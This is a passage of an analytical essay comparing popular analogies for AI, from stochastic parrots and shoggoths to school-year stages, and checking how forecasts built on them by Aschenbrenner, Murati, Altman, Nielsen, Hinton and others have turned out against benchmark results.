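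*Jagged Intelligence*, an article in The Yale Review by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is often critical of claims about AI, lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing open problems among AI's recent successes. Anyone who took the "parrot" analogy to mean that AI's ability would level off near where it was in 2021 or 2023 was wrong about mathematics. But these results are weak evidence of how well AI writes essays or gives legal advice, where no program can mark the answer.

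They also neither strengthen nor weaken the parrot paper's claim about meaning. That paper already held that a model can pass tests of understanding by manipulating form, and a mathematics score is another test result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats what a system can do and which capacities lie behind it as separate questions. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey in which language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

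Studies of models' internal workings give more direct evidence about meaning. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. So a system that learns only from sequences of symbols can form a model of what the symbols refer to, at least when they refer to something as simple as a 64-square board. A defender of the parrot analogy can reply that this doesn't show the same is possible for physical objects such as bears and sticks.

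However, if no score could show that a model understands, nobody can use its lack of understanding to predict what it will score next year. Bender has also made testable claims, such as the conclusion in her slides for a 2023 lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto that there are "almost no appropriate use cases" for the technology (Bender, 2023). Lin describes a 2024 randomized trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, which was not statistically significant. In a follow-up trial, doctor and model assessed each case separately before the model combined their views, and accuracy was between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The trials used written cases, so they are evidence against the view that the technology is useless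 in medicine but don't address Bender's concerns about bias and accountability.

### Tools: a calculator for words

Simon Willison kept seeing people use chatbots as search engines, so he offered a different analogy in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"* (2023). He points out that one small model of the time fitted into a 3.9-gigabyte file, which can't hold every fact somebody might ask about. These systems are good at working with language, so he recommends pasting the facts into the prompt and asking the model to summarise them, pull out the main points, suggest a title or rewrite them in the voice of a seventeenth-century pirate.

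The advice about facts was good. Lin cites a test of current knowledge in which adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%.

The blogger Andy Baio objected to the comparison at once, noting that a calculator always returns the same answer to the same input, while a language model gives a slightly different reply each time. Willison added this point to his post. Anthony Bucci objected later that year that a calculator, unlike a chatbot, has a fixed set of uses and well-understood behaviour. The two also differ in reliability, which matters for safety. Hardly anyone checks a calculator, but Willison had caught two search chatbots, Bing and Bard, adding invented material to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

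As a forecast, the calculator analogy implies that people will keep directing AI. A calculator's user chooses every operation, and newer calculators have more functions but never start a calculation themselves. AI agents fit this analogy less well. Lin explains that the surrounding software can treat a model's output as a command, run it, and put the result into the next prompt, repeatedly. The model still predicts the next word at each step, but the system as a whole takes actions. A language model that researchers connected to genetics databases in this way scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

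Progress has not been steady either. Willison (2026) wrote in January that the models of the previous November were only incrementally better, but had crossed an "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) calls that November an inflection point, especially for coding. The calculator analogy is still right that a person normally decides what the work is for, even if software now chooses most of the steps.

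### Alien minds: space visitors, shoggoths and ghosts

Shortly after ChatGPT came out, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to people in an eerily human way. Mollick similarly compares AI to an alien person. These images are meant to stop people from assuming that anything that talks like a person has a person's strengths and weaknesses. They imply that school years and job grades predict little about AI, because a mind with a different origin need not develop through those stages.

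The shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's story *At the Mountains of Madness*. A cartoon that spread widely among AI researchers shows it wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the model after its first training on huge amounts of text, when it can continue a text in anybody's voice and has no character of its own. The mask stands for the later training that makes it a polite assistant. Barak calls the shoggoth the perfect metaphor because nobody knows what one is, so everyone can take it to mean what they already think AI is.

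The mask is the part of the image that can be checked, and it is partly wrong. Lin explains that later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no untouched creature underneath. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which declines to discuss politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of this censorship comes from filters that the company runs around the model, which do resemble a mask, and some is in the model's parameters. Outside groups have since removed much of the trained-in censorship through further training or editing, while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The trained-in behaviour is therefore not permanent, but removing it means changing the model itself.

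In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, compares language models to ghosts because they begin as imitations of documents that people have left behind, with some further training on top. He was responding to an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks that AI should learn from experience as animals do. Karpathy replies that animals don't start from nothing, since evolution has prepared their brains, whereas language models lack this preparation. Developers might gradually make the ghosts more like animals, but he also thinks it possible that ghosts will relate to animals as planes relate to birds. In that case, animal development would be a poor guide to how AI will progress.

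A ghost is in one respect a better image than an alien, because a language model is trained mostly on what people wrote, whereas a visitor from space would know nothing about people. But Karpathy still compared agents with human workers. In a podcast interview that October, quoted by Willison, he said that agents could not yet stand in for an employee or an intern, partly because "they don't have continual learning", meaning lasting improvement from experience in use. He expected the work to take about a decade, a forecast he based on a list of missing abilities and not on the ghost analogy.

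Mitchell's (2024) criticism in *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* applies to any image of AI as an individual mind, however strange. She starts from Sejnowski's comparison of AI to an alien and argues that the wide variety of metaphors shows how little researchers agree about what language models are. People who picture AI as a mind are inclined to trust or fear it, and researchers give it intelligence and personality tests that they would never give to an encyclopedia. According to a commentary on the website of NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, Mitchell wants metaphors that present AI as a computational exercise in simulating particular tasks. That description is safer, but it doesn't help predict which tasks AI will simulate next.

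The alien analogy has the same weakness when used for forecasting. It can show why a prediction based on human development may be wrong, but aliens have almost no known features from which to derive a better one. People who do derive a forecast usually treat the alien as a new species. They argue that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so an AI several times larger than a human brain might dominate people as people dominate chimpanzees. Barak objected that intelligence has many dimensions, and that even top mathematicians differ in which theorems they can prove, so no single ranking covers them all. He expected a long period of jaggedness, with people and AI each better at different things.

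Barak also estimated how long this period would last. Under Moore's law, the historical tendency of chips to double in capacity about every two years, a tenfold increase in computing power takes nearly seven years. If the hardest skills need *X* more tenfold increases than the easiest, the period lasts about 7*X* years. Barak cites an estimate that a benchmark typically takes three to four such increases to go from the first results above chance to the highest scores, or 21 to 28 years. But FrontierMath Tier 4 went from about 5% to saturation in 14 months. Barak's figure assumed that chips would be the main source of progress, and developers have since raised spending and improved their training methods much faster than chips have improved. His point about different profiles may still be right, but the pace he derived has not held in mathematics.

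### Earlier technologies: electricity, print and bureaucracy

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity" around 2017, meaning that AI would transform almost every industry. Sceptics of rapid change use the same comparison, because economic historians have found that electricity took a very long time to have that effect.

The most developed comparison with earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

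They distinguish four processes that people often treat as one. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up the other three processes as much.

Turning a method into a product takes time because people cannot yet depend on a system that only usually works. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which the health software company Epic sold to American hospitals. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting what doctors already knew. Where mistakes can kill, developers have to find such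 faults in the field, and regulators, with good reason, slow the process further.

Then users have to learn what the product is good for, and organisations have to change. Here Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David's study of electric power. A steam-driven factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The gains came once each machine had its own motor, because a factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, training and ways of organising staff, which firms had to work out by trial and error. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity.

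The conclusion is that even a sudden jump in what models can do would reach the economy slowly, because people and institutions take time to adapt. The sepsis and factory cases support this explanation well, but they give weaker support to the estimate of decades, which assumes that organisations will take as long to absorb AI as they took to absorb electric motors.

The strongest reply to the comparison with electricity is that AI may spread faster. Electricity needed power stations, wires and rebuilt factories, whereas a new model can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. More importantly, an AI agent can do some of the work of fitting itself into a firm, such as rewriting old software, drafting procedures or training staff, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. More capable agents may shorten the delay further. New firms can also organise themselves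 around AI from the start and take customers from those that adapt slowly, and AI companies can use their models to speed up their own research without waiting for any other industry.

Programming gives this reply some support. In a February 2026 passage that Willison reproduces, Karpathy says that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that they were already extremely disruptive to the usual way of programming. He is describing a change that took months, but he is only one expert, and programming is the field that suits AI best, because programmers can test code easily, undo most mistakes and often choose their own tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect quick adoption there and slow adoption in hospitals. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the economy resembles programming, and on whether agents can take over the reorganisation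 or only the tasks within it.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are not intelligent agents but a new way for people to use what others have written and recorded, as writing, print and libraries were. Models also reorganise and condense that information, as markets condense the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into prices and bureaucracies condense people's lives into categories. Such technologies changed societies profoundly, and societies built institutions to manage them, such as editors for the printing press. The comparison directs attention to who gains power, whose work the models draw on, and which rules people will need, but it does not predict how fast models will improve.

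Barak was responding to an earlier version of the argument, which Farrell and Shalizi published in the *Economist* in 2023. He finds it an interesting perspective but rejects Farrell's remark that language models are "nothing new". People use ChatGPT as a tutor, a researcher and a coding assistant, and no market or bureaucracy does any of these jobs. FrontierMath is a harder case for the comparison, because the solutions to its problems were not public. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that a market price is also new information that no single trader had. But an agent that works toward a goal for hours, taking actions along the way, is much less like a library than a chatbot is, so their comparison was easier to defend before such agents became common.

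### Barak's case against "AI is like X"

Barak's objection applies to analogies for AI generally. He thinks that AI built on deep learning, which trains very large networks of adjustable parameters, is a fundamentally new kind of thing that nobody understands well enough to predict by comparison. He is equally distrustful of articles that claim AI is nothing new because it is just like something else and articles that claim AI will certainly have some effect because something else did.

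Barak includes his own comparisons in the warning. He had argued that human learning is a better model for deep learning than traditional statistics is. If so, AI systems should benefit greatly from a curriculum that moves from easy material to hard, as schoolchildren do. He had yet to see a convincing demonstration that they do, although choosing better material seems to help.

The word "computer" is another of his examples. From the 1700s it meant a person who calculated for a living, so the machine was named after the job it would eliminate. NASA still employed human computers into the 1960s. Someone reasoning from the name could have predicted the loss of that job, but would have missed nearly everything else that people now do with computers.

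Barak uses metaphors in teaching and research, and has proposed one himself, the "intelligence forklift", but he advises keeping them narrow, by saying that one aspect of AI is like something else, or that certain systems used in a certain way are. Chiang's photocopier meets this standard when it is used to explain why a chatbot without access to sources invents plausible figures. Narrow comparisons are easier to test, but anyone trying to predict what AI will be able to do in ten years will need many of them and will have to decide how they fit together.

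## Forecasts drawn from analogies, and how earlier ones turned out

Barak wants forecasters to combine many narrow comparisons. A quicker method, stage-based forecasting, is to take one series of human stages, such as school years or job grades, decide which stage today's AI has reached, assume a rate of progress and predict what comes next. Each step can go wrong. The series may not suit machines, the chosen stage depends on which tasks the forecaster happened to look at, the rate can change, and the next stage may require something that no earlier stage did.

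### Aschenbrenner's school years

The best-known example comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner based these labels on what had impressed people about each model. GPT-2 could write a half-coherent story about unicorns but could barely count to five, GPT-3 could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic, and GPT-4 outscored the vast majority of high-school pupils on college entrance tests. He expects a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which would probably produce models that outperform people with doctorates and can do the whole job of an AI researcher. This is what he means by artificial general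 intelligence (AGI).

He ties the stages to effective compute, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, he counts that as a tenfold increase. He measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and says that models reliably improve with each one.

Aschenbrenner writes no equation, but his argument amounts to a straight line:

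*stage* = *a* + *b* × log10(*E*).

Here *E* is a model's effective compute as a multiple of GPT-2's, *a* is GPT-2's stage, and *b* is how far each tenfold increase in *E* moves a model up the series. He uses Epoch AI's estimates that training took about 4 × 10^21 arithmetic operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, that is an increase of about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He adds one or two orders of magnitude for better methods, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

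The stages also need numbers, and a pupil's age is the obvious choice. If the preschooler is 5 and the high-schooler 17, then *a* is 5 and *b* is 12 years divided by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or 2.0 to 2.7 years per order of magnitude. GPT-3 had roughly two orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-2, so the line puts it at 9 or 10 years old, which fits Aschenbrenner's description of it as an elementary pupil. But elementary school lasts from about age 6 to 11, so any *b* between 0.5 and 3 would also have put GPT-3 there.

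He expects compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. The best guess gives an age of 27 to 30, when many people finish a doctorate or begin a research career. Three orders of magnitude give 23 to 25, and six give 29 to 33. So even if the line is exactly right, his uncertainty about compute leaves a range from a recent graduate to an established researcher.

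The calculation also assumes that every year of age adds the same amount of ability. Between 5 and 17, a child learns to read, calculate and follow an abstract argument. Between 17 and 29, a future researcher learns one field in depth, including which of its questions are worth several years of work. Nobody has a unit that makes these two gains equal, and a different measure of ability would put the same compute at a different stage. Barak's figures for the two versions of GPT-3 show how much the choice of measure matters, since the larger version was only slightly better at predicting text but about ten times as good at subtraction.

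There is also little evidence that *b* is constant. Two of the three models are enough to determine the line, which leaves only GPT-3 to test it. The line also omits what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step or using tools. He thinks these gains were roughly as large as those from compute, though he admits that the two are hard to put on the same scale. If unhobbling accounts for part of the climb from preschooler to high-schooler, the *b* calculated above is too high, because the calculation attributes the whole climb to compute.

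In AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, a newsletter writer who read Aschenbrenner's essay a year after it appeared reports that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's larger successor to GPT-4, was underwhelming. OpenAI's o3, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, seemed to him at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He wonders whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the predicted abilities arrived by 2027 through unhobbling alone. That would vindicate Aschenbrenner's conclusion but not his trend line, which would then be no guide to the years after 2027.

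The timetable also depends on how fast compute grows. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child, since his numbers have it gaining 12 years of age in 4 calendar years. But he expects the growth in spending and the gains from specialised chips to run out around the end of the decade. Moore's law at its fastest gave 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. At that pace, with the same *b*, the child would age between two and five months a year. Better methods would add to that, but the same line that gives an AI researcher by 2027 gives very slow progress in the 2030s, as Aschenbrenner says. He also grants that progress might stall sooner if developers run out of text to train on before they find a substitute.

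Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, rejects the comparison of GPT-4 to a high-schooler. He points out that a typical high-schooler can't write a shopping list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Putting human and machine development on one axis hides such differences. Aschenbrenner had conceded that GPT-4 was uneven and that the comparison was "highly imperfect", and he attributed most of the gaps to hobbling.

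Some of Kannegieter's other evidence is out of date. He cited the ARC test of abstract puzzles, on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%, as a sign that models could not reason. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on the original version, a result the ARC Prize Foundation verified. His objection to the single axis does not depend on such scores, and a model that beats most people at puzzles but still invents court cases fits it fairly well.

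### Toddlers, students and geniuses

Others have matched the same models to different ages and levels of education. Four days after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*, she compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and said that PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks might take a year and a half. The college's own report, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), also includes the qualification "for specific tasks". Altman dropped that qualification fourteen months later. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him as saying that GPT-3 felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like "an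 expert in any topic".

| Forecaster | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Elementary pupil | Smart high-schooler | Better than people with doctorates by the end of 2027 |
| Murati (June 2024) | Toddler | Smart high-schooler | PhD level on specific tasks around the end of 2025 |
| Nielsen (September 2024) | Not placed | Smart high-school graduate | College graduate in 2025, 200 people with doctorates in 2027 |
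| Altman (August 2025) | High-school student | College student | PhD-level expert, already reached with GPT-5 |

By Aschenbrenner's figures, GPT-4 had 2.5 to 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. If Murati's toddler is 2 and her high-schooler 17, her *b* is between 3.8 and 6 years per order of magnitude. If Altman's students are 16 and 20, his is between 1.0 and 1.6. The two are executives of the same company describing the same two models, but their analogies imply rates that differ almost fourfold, because Murati sees 15 years of growth and Altman 4 over the same increase in compute. They still agree that the next stage is a doctorate because it is the last stage of formal education, and the order of those stages probably did more to produce the forecast than any measured rate.

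Murati's date looks accurate if we accept Altman's description of GPT-5, but then the company that made the forecast also judged whether it had come true, based on how a conversation felt. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is a better check. Specialists with doctorates score around 80% in their own fields, and GPT-5 scored 88.4% without tools (Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). That supports Murati's narrower wording, "for specific tasks". Altman's "any topic" would need evidence from many more fields. A doctorate also certifies that its holder has carried out a long piece of original research, which GPQA does not test.

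For AI beyond the doctorate level, forecasters tend to use numbers of people as the comparison instead of higher grades. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who heads Anthropic, describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working faster than a person. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. By January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expected it within a year or two. Amodei writes on his website that it is likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more compute and data, hold for only a year or two longer.

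Amodei's forecast is easier to check than the school series because he wrote down what the system must be able to do, including proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. He repeated that definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026. The word "country" is less helpful, because a country's inhabitants differ in training and opinion and catch one another's mistakes, whereas a million copies of one model may all overlook the same error. Whether copies can check each other as well as separate people do is part of the neutral analogy, and the expected benefits depend heavily on it.

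### Two readings of the intern

The analogy "AI is an intern" supports two opposite forecasts. One is that AI will be promoted through the ranks as interns are, so today's AI intern will be tomorrow's manager. The other is that AI will stay junior for as long as a firm uses it, because it starts afresh every morning and, however brilliant it may be, never gets to know the firm. The coworker that Mollick imagined in 2024, who forgets everything at the end of each conversation, fits the second forecast.

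Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not yet read the company's documents or met the team. Such a person is of little use on the first day but quite useful after a month. GPT-4 never gets past the first day, which he considers another limitation that developers can remove. He expects models that can take in very long inputs to read the firm's files and message history, as a new hire would, and eventually to work like remote employees.

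The forecast that an AI "intern" will be promoted assumes more than rising ability. A firm promotes people who have learned its business from the inside, and it gives them new duties, such as answering for other people's work. An AI system that gets better at the intern's tasks has met only part of this. If the improvement comes from a new model, the firm has in effect replaced its intern with a better-qualified stranger. If this happens often enough, it may look like promotion from outside, but the careers of human interns are then a poor guide to how fast it will happen.

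One test would be to keep a single model, with no updates, on the same work for six months, with access to all the notes it makes, and count how often the staff correct it. If corrections become rarer, the model is gaining experience, as the promotion reading of the intern analogy requires. If they stay level and drop only when the developer releases a new model, the improvement comes from replacing the intern.

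Another test would show whether models fall short because they lack documents or because they lack experience. A firm could give a model everything a new employee gets to read, then compare its work with a five-year employee's on tasks that depend on knowing the firm. Aschenbrenner's account implies that most of the gap between them should close. Skycak would expect a good part of it to remain, since in his view much of what senior people know is not public, and some of it may not be written down.

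The comparison would have to be repeated with each new release. If general test scores rise quickly while the gap on firm-specific work hardly changes, the first-day reading is right in the respect that matters to employers. If the gap shrinks about as fast as the scores rise, the models' lack of memory makes little practical difference, and the promotion forecast comes true even though the models don't learn on the job as a promoted employee would. Research on continual learning could also make the first-day reading obsolete.

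### From Turing's child to Hinton's coyote

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers build a machine with the mind of a child and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. He also saw where the comparison would fail, since a machine without legs could not be told to go out and fill the coal scuttle.

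In the same paper, Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about 10^9 binary digits would do well in his imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. He expected an average interrogator to have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. No program managed this by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute tests took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. Turing's forecast was therefore about 25 years early. He was right that the machine would have to learn, but the notebook in his analogy was far too small, because GPT-3's parameters alone need more than a thousand times the memory he proposed. GPT-3's training also differed from a child's education, since it consisted mainly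 of predicting the next word across more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, using steps like those people described when thinking aloud. If people and programs solve problems by the same kind of process, extending the programs from puzzles to the rest of human work can look like a matter of effort. In 1985 computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation. Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

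In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott blamed part of such overconfidence on the names researchers gave their code. They would call a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then half believe that it understood. Newell and Simon had called one of their programs the General Problem Solver, and McDermott thought the name "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less needless excitement. He advised programmers to give a procedure a meaningless label such as G0034 and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood something. The same exercise works on comparisons to levels of education. "Scores 88% on GPQA" describes the same result as "PhD-level" without suggesting that the model can plan a three-year research project.

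The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the idea that early successes in AI were first steps on a continuous path. He liked a remark by his brother Stuart, an engineer, that this idea was like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey gets higher with every branch, but climbing can't take it past the top of the tree. The analogy fit the rule-based programs of the 1960s well. Researchers never extended them to common sense, and most of the recent progress has come from a different method, learning from data.

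Dreyfus's analogy of climbing a tree to reach the moon does not show where the top of the tree is, so a sceptic can apply it to any method at any time. It becomes a forecast only when the sceptic names something the method will never do. Dreyfus named common sense, and that held up better than his scornful remarks about chess programs in 1965. Two years later he lost a game to one, Mac Hack.

In his 1999 book *Robot*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast robots with the abilities of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the human retina and, because the brain is about 100,000 times larger, about 10^14 to do the work of the whole brain. The hardware arrived more or less on time. By 2022, a single graphics card for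 home computers could do nearly 10^14 arithmetic operations per second.

AI's abilities came in a different order from Moravec's series of animals. In 2020, the year Moravec had matched to the mouse, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could write a passable essay but had no body, while no robot could move about an unfamiliar house as a mouse does. Moravec had given a reason to expect this in 1988, when he observed that it is easier to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His estimate of the brain's computing power was therefore a better guide than the animals he attached to it.

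In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used several biological quantities as "anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is 10^24 operations if the brain performs 10^15 per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Another was the computation of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She combined the anchors with forecasts of prices and spending to get a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI.

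The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. At Aschenbrenner's best-guess rate of 5 orders in four years, developers would cover that distance in about 14 years, but with Moore's law alone it would take more than a century. GPT-4's training used 8 to 40 times the computation of the lifetime anchor, the lower of the two, and GPT-4 did not have all the abilities of an adult. Cotra had given that anchor little weight. In 2022 she moved her median forecast about a decade earlier, to about 2040, because she had a more specific and somewhat lower bar in mind for what the AI needs to do, and because she thought it more plausible that fairly simple training would be enough.

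In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared the radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. By 2025, software could read many kinds of scan well and American regulators had cleared hundreds of such products, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists and training programmes there offered a record number of places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

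Hinton's comparison of radiologists to a coyote that has run off a cliff treats reading scans as the whole job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the report. Simon had similarly generalized from a task that machines were beginning to do to everything that people do. Hospitals' slow adoption of new methods may have added to Hinton's error, but even immediate adoption would have automated one task and left radiologists with much of their job.

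### Forecasts that were too slow

Sceptical forecasts have failed just as clearly, especially in the last five years. In 2021 researchers published MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best models scored about 5%. They wrote that if current trends continued, making models larger would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning. Professional forecasters predicted scores for June 2022, and Aschenbrenner's chart shows that the actual score, about 50%, was far above the top of their range. By 2024 the best models scored over 90%.

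In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029. GPT-3.5 had just got a D. GPT-4 got an A two months later. That would be an extraordinary improvement for a human student, so anyone who judged the odds by experience with students would have been badly misled. How hard a problem is for people, or how long they must study to solve it, turned out to be a poor guide to how long models would need.

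Aschenbrenner, who relied on trends, has done better so far. Dubach, who keeps a personal blog, compared Aschenbrenner's essay with events up to May 2026 and found most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure fulfilled or on track, and most of its political ones unfulfilled or reversed. Aschenbrenner expected models to master the GPQA benchmark within a generation or two, and they did so in about 18 months. He also expected large gains from letting models think for longer, and OpenAI released o1, the first model of this kind, a few months later. He expected the American government to take over the leading laboratories and tighten its export controls on chips, but it did not take over the laboratories, and it loosened the controls.

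The successful forecasts, however, are mostly extrapolations of things people can measure. Comparisons to levels of schooling are harder to score. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025 or 2026 the machines would outpace many college graduates. In autumn 2025, AGI Friday accepted this for homework and exams, but added that agents sent to do something on the open internet still mostly failed. His main claim, that models will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, has another year to run. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI, which has reason to be optimistic, gives a later target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

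Nielsen gave the school series the firmest dates. In September 2024 he expected AI to match a smart college graduate with many bachelor's degrees in 2025 and a team of 200 people with doctorates in 2027, and to surpass any human in 2030. He reasoned that each generation takes about ten times as much training compute as the one before and that generations are about two years apart. In the equation above, his *b* is far from constant, because one tenfold increase in compute takes AI from a school-leaver to a graduate and the next takes it from a graduate to the 200-person team.

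| Nielsen's stage | Evidence by October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: smart college graduate with many degrees | Models beat specialists on GPQA and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but agents were unreliable at everyday work on a computer. | Too low for exams, too high for unsupervised work |
| 2027: team of 200 people with doctorates | GPT-6 Astra has all but exhausted FrontierMath's hardest problems, and hundreds of agents can work at once, but people still choose the questions and often have to step in. | Not yet due; ahead in mathematics and in numbers, behind in independence |
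| 2030: better than any human | None that could settle it. | Open |

Some of the evidence on independence comes from OpenAI. In "Research acceleration" it announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. But more than half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026). A supervisor of 200 people with doctorates would not expect to intervene that often. OpenAI calls the system an intern, a word that Nielsen predicted would be misleading by 2025.

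His forecast about errors was more cautious than his forecast about grades. He wrote that nobody should let AI work alone where every detail must be correct, and that this would probably still be true of the 2025 generation. He was right, and he didn't need to compare AI to a student to predict it.

Larger groups of forecasters have tended to predict slower progress. Kannegieter cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to automate work like their own by about 2060. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in such contests. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

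The Institute has since drawn the same conclusion about its current panel. According to "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research" (2026), recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), which reports a spring survey of the same panel, the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The benchmark results are a good reason to expect higher scores sooner than the panel does, but a weaker reason to expect AGI before 2050, because no benchmark yet covers all those occupations.

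## Task tests of whether AI performs like a junior worker

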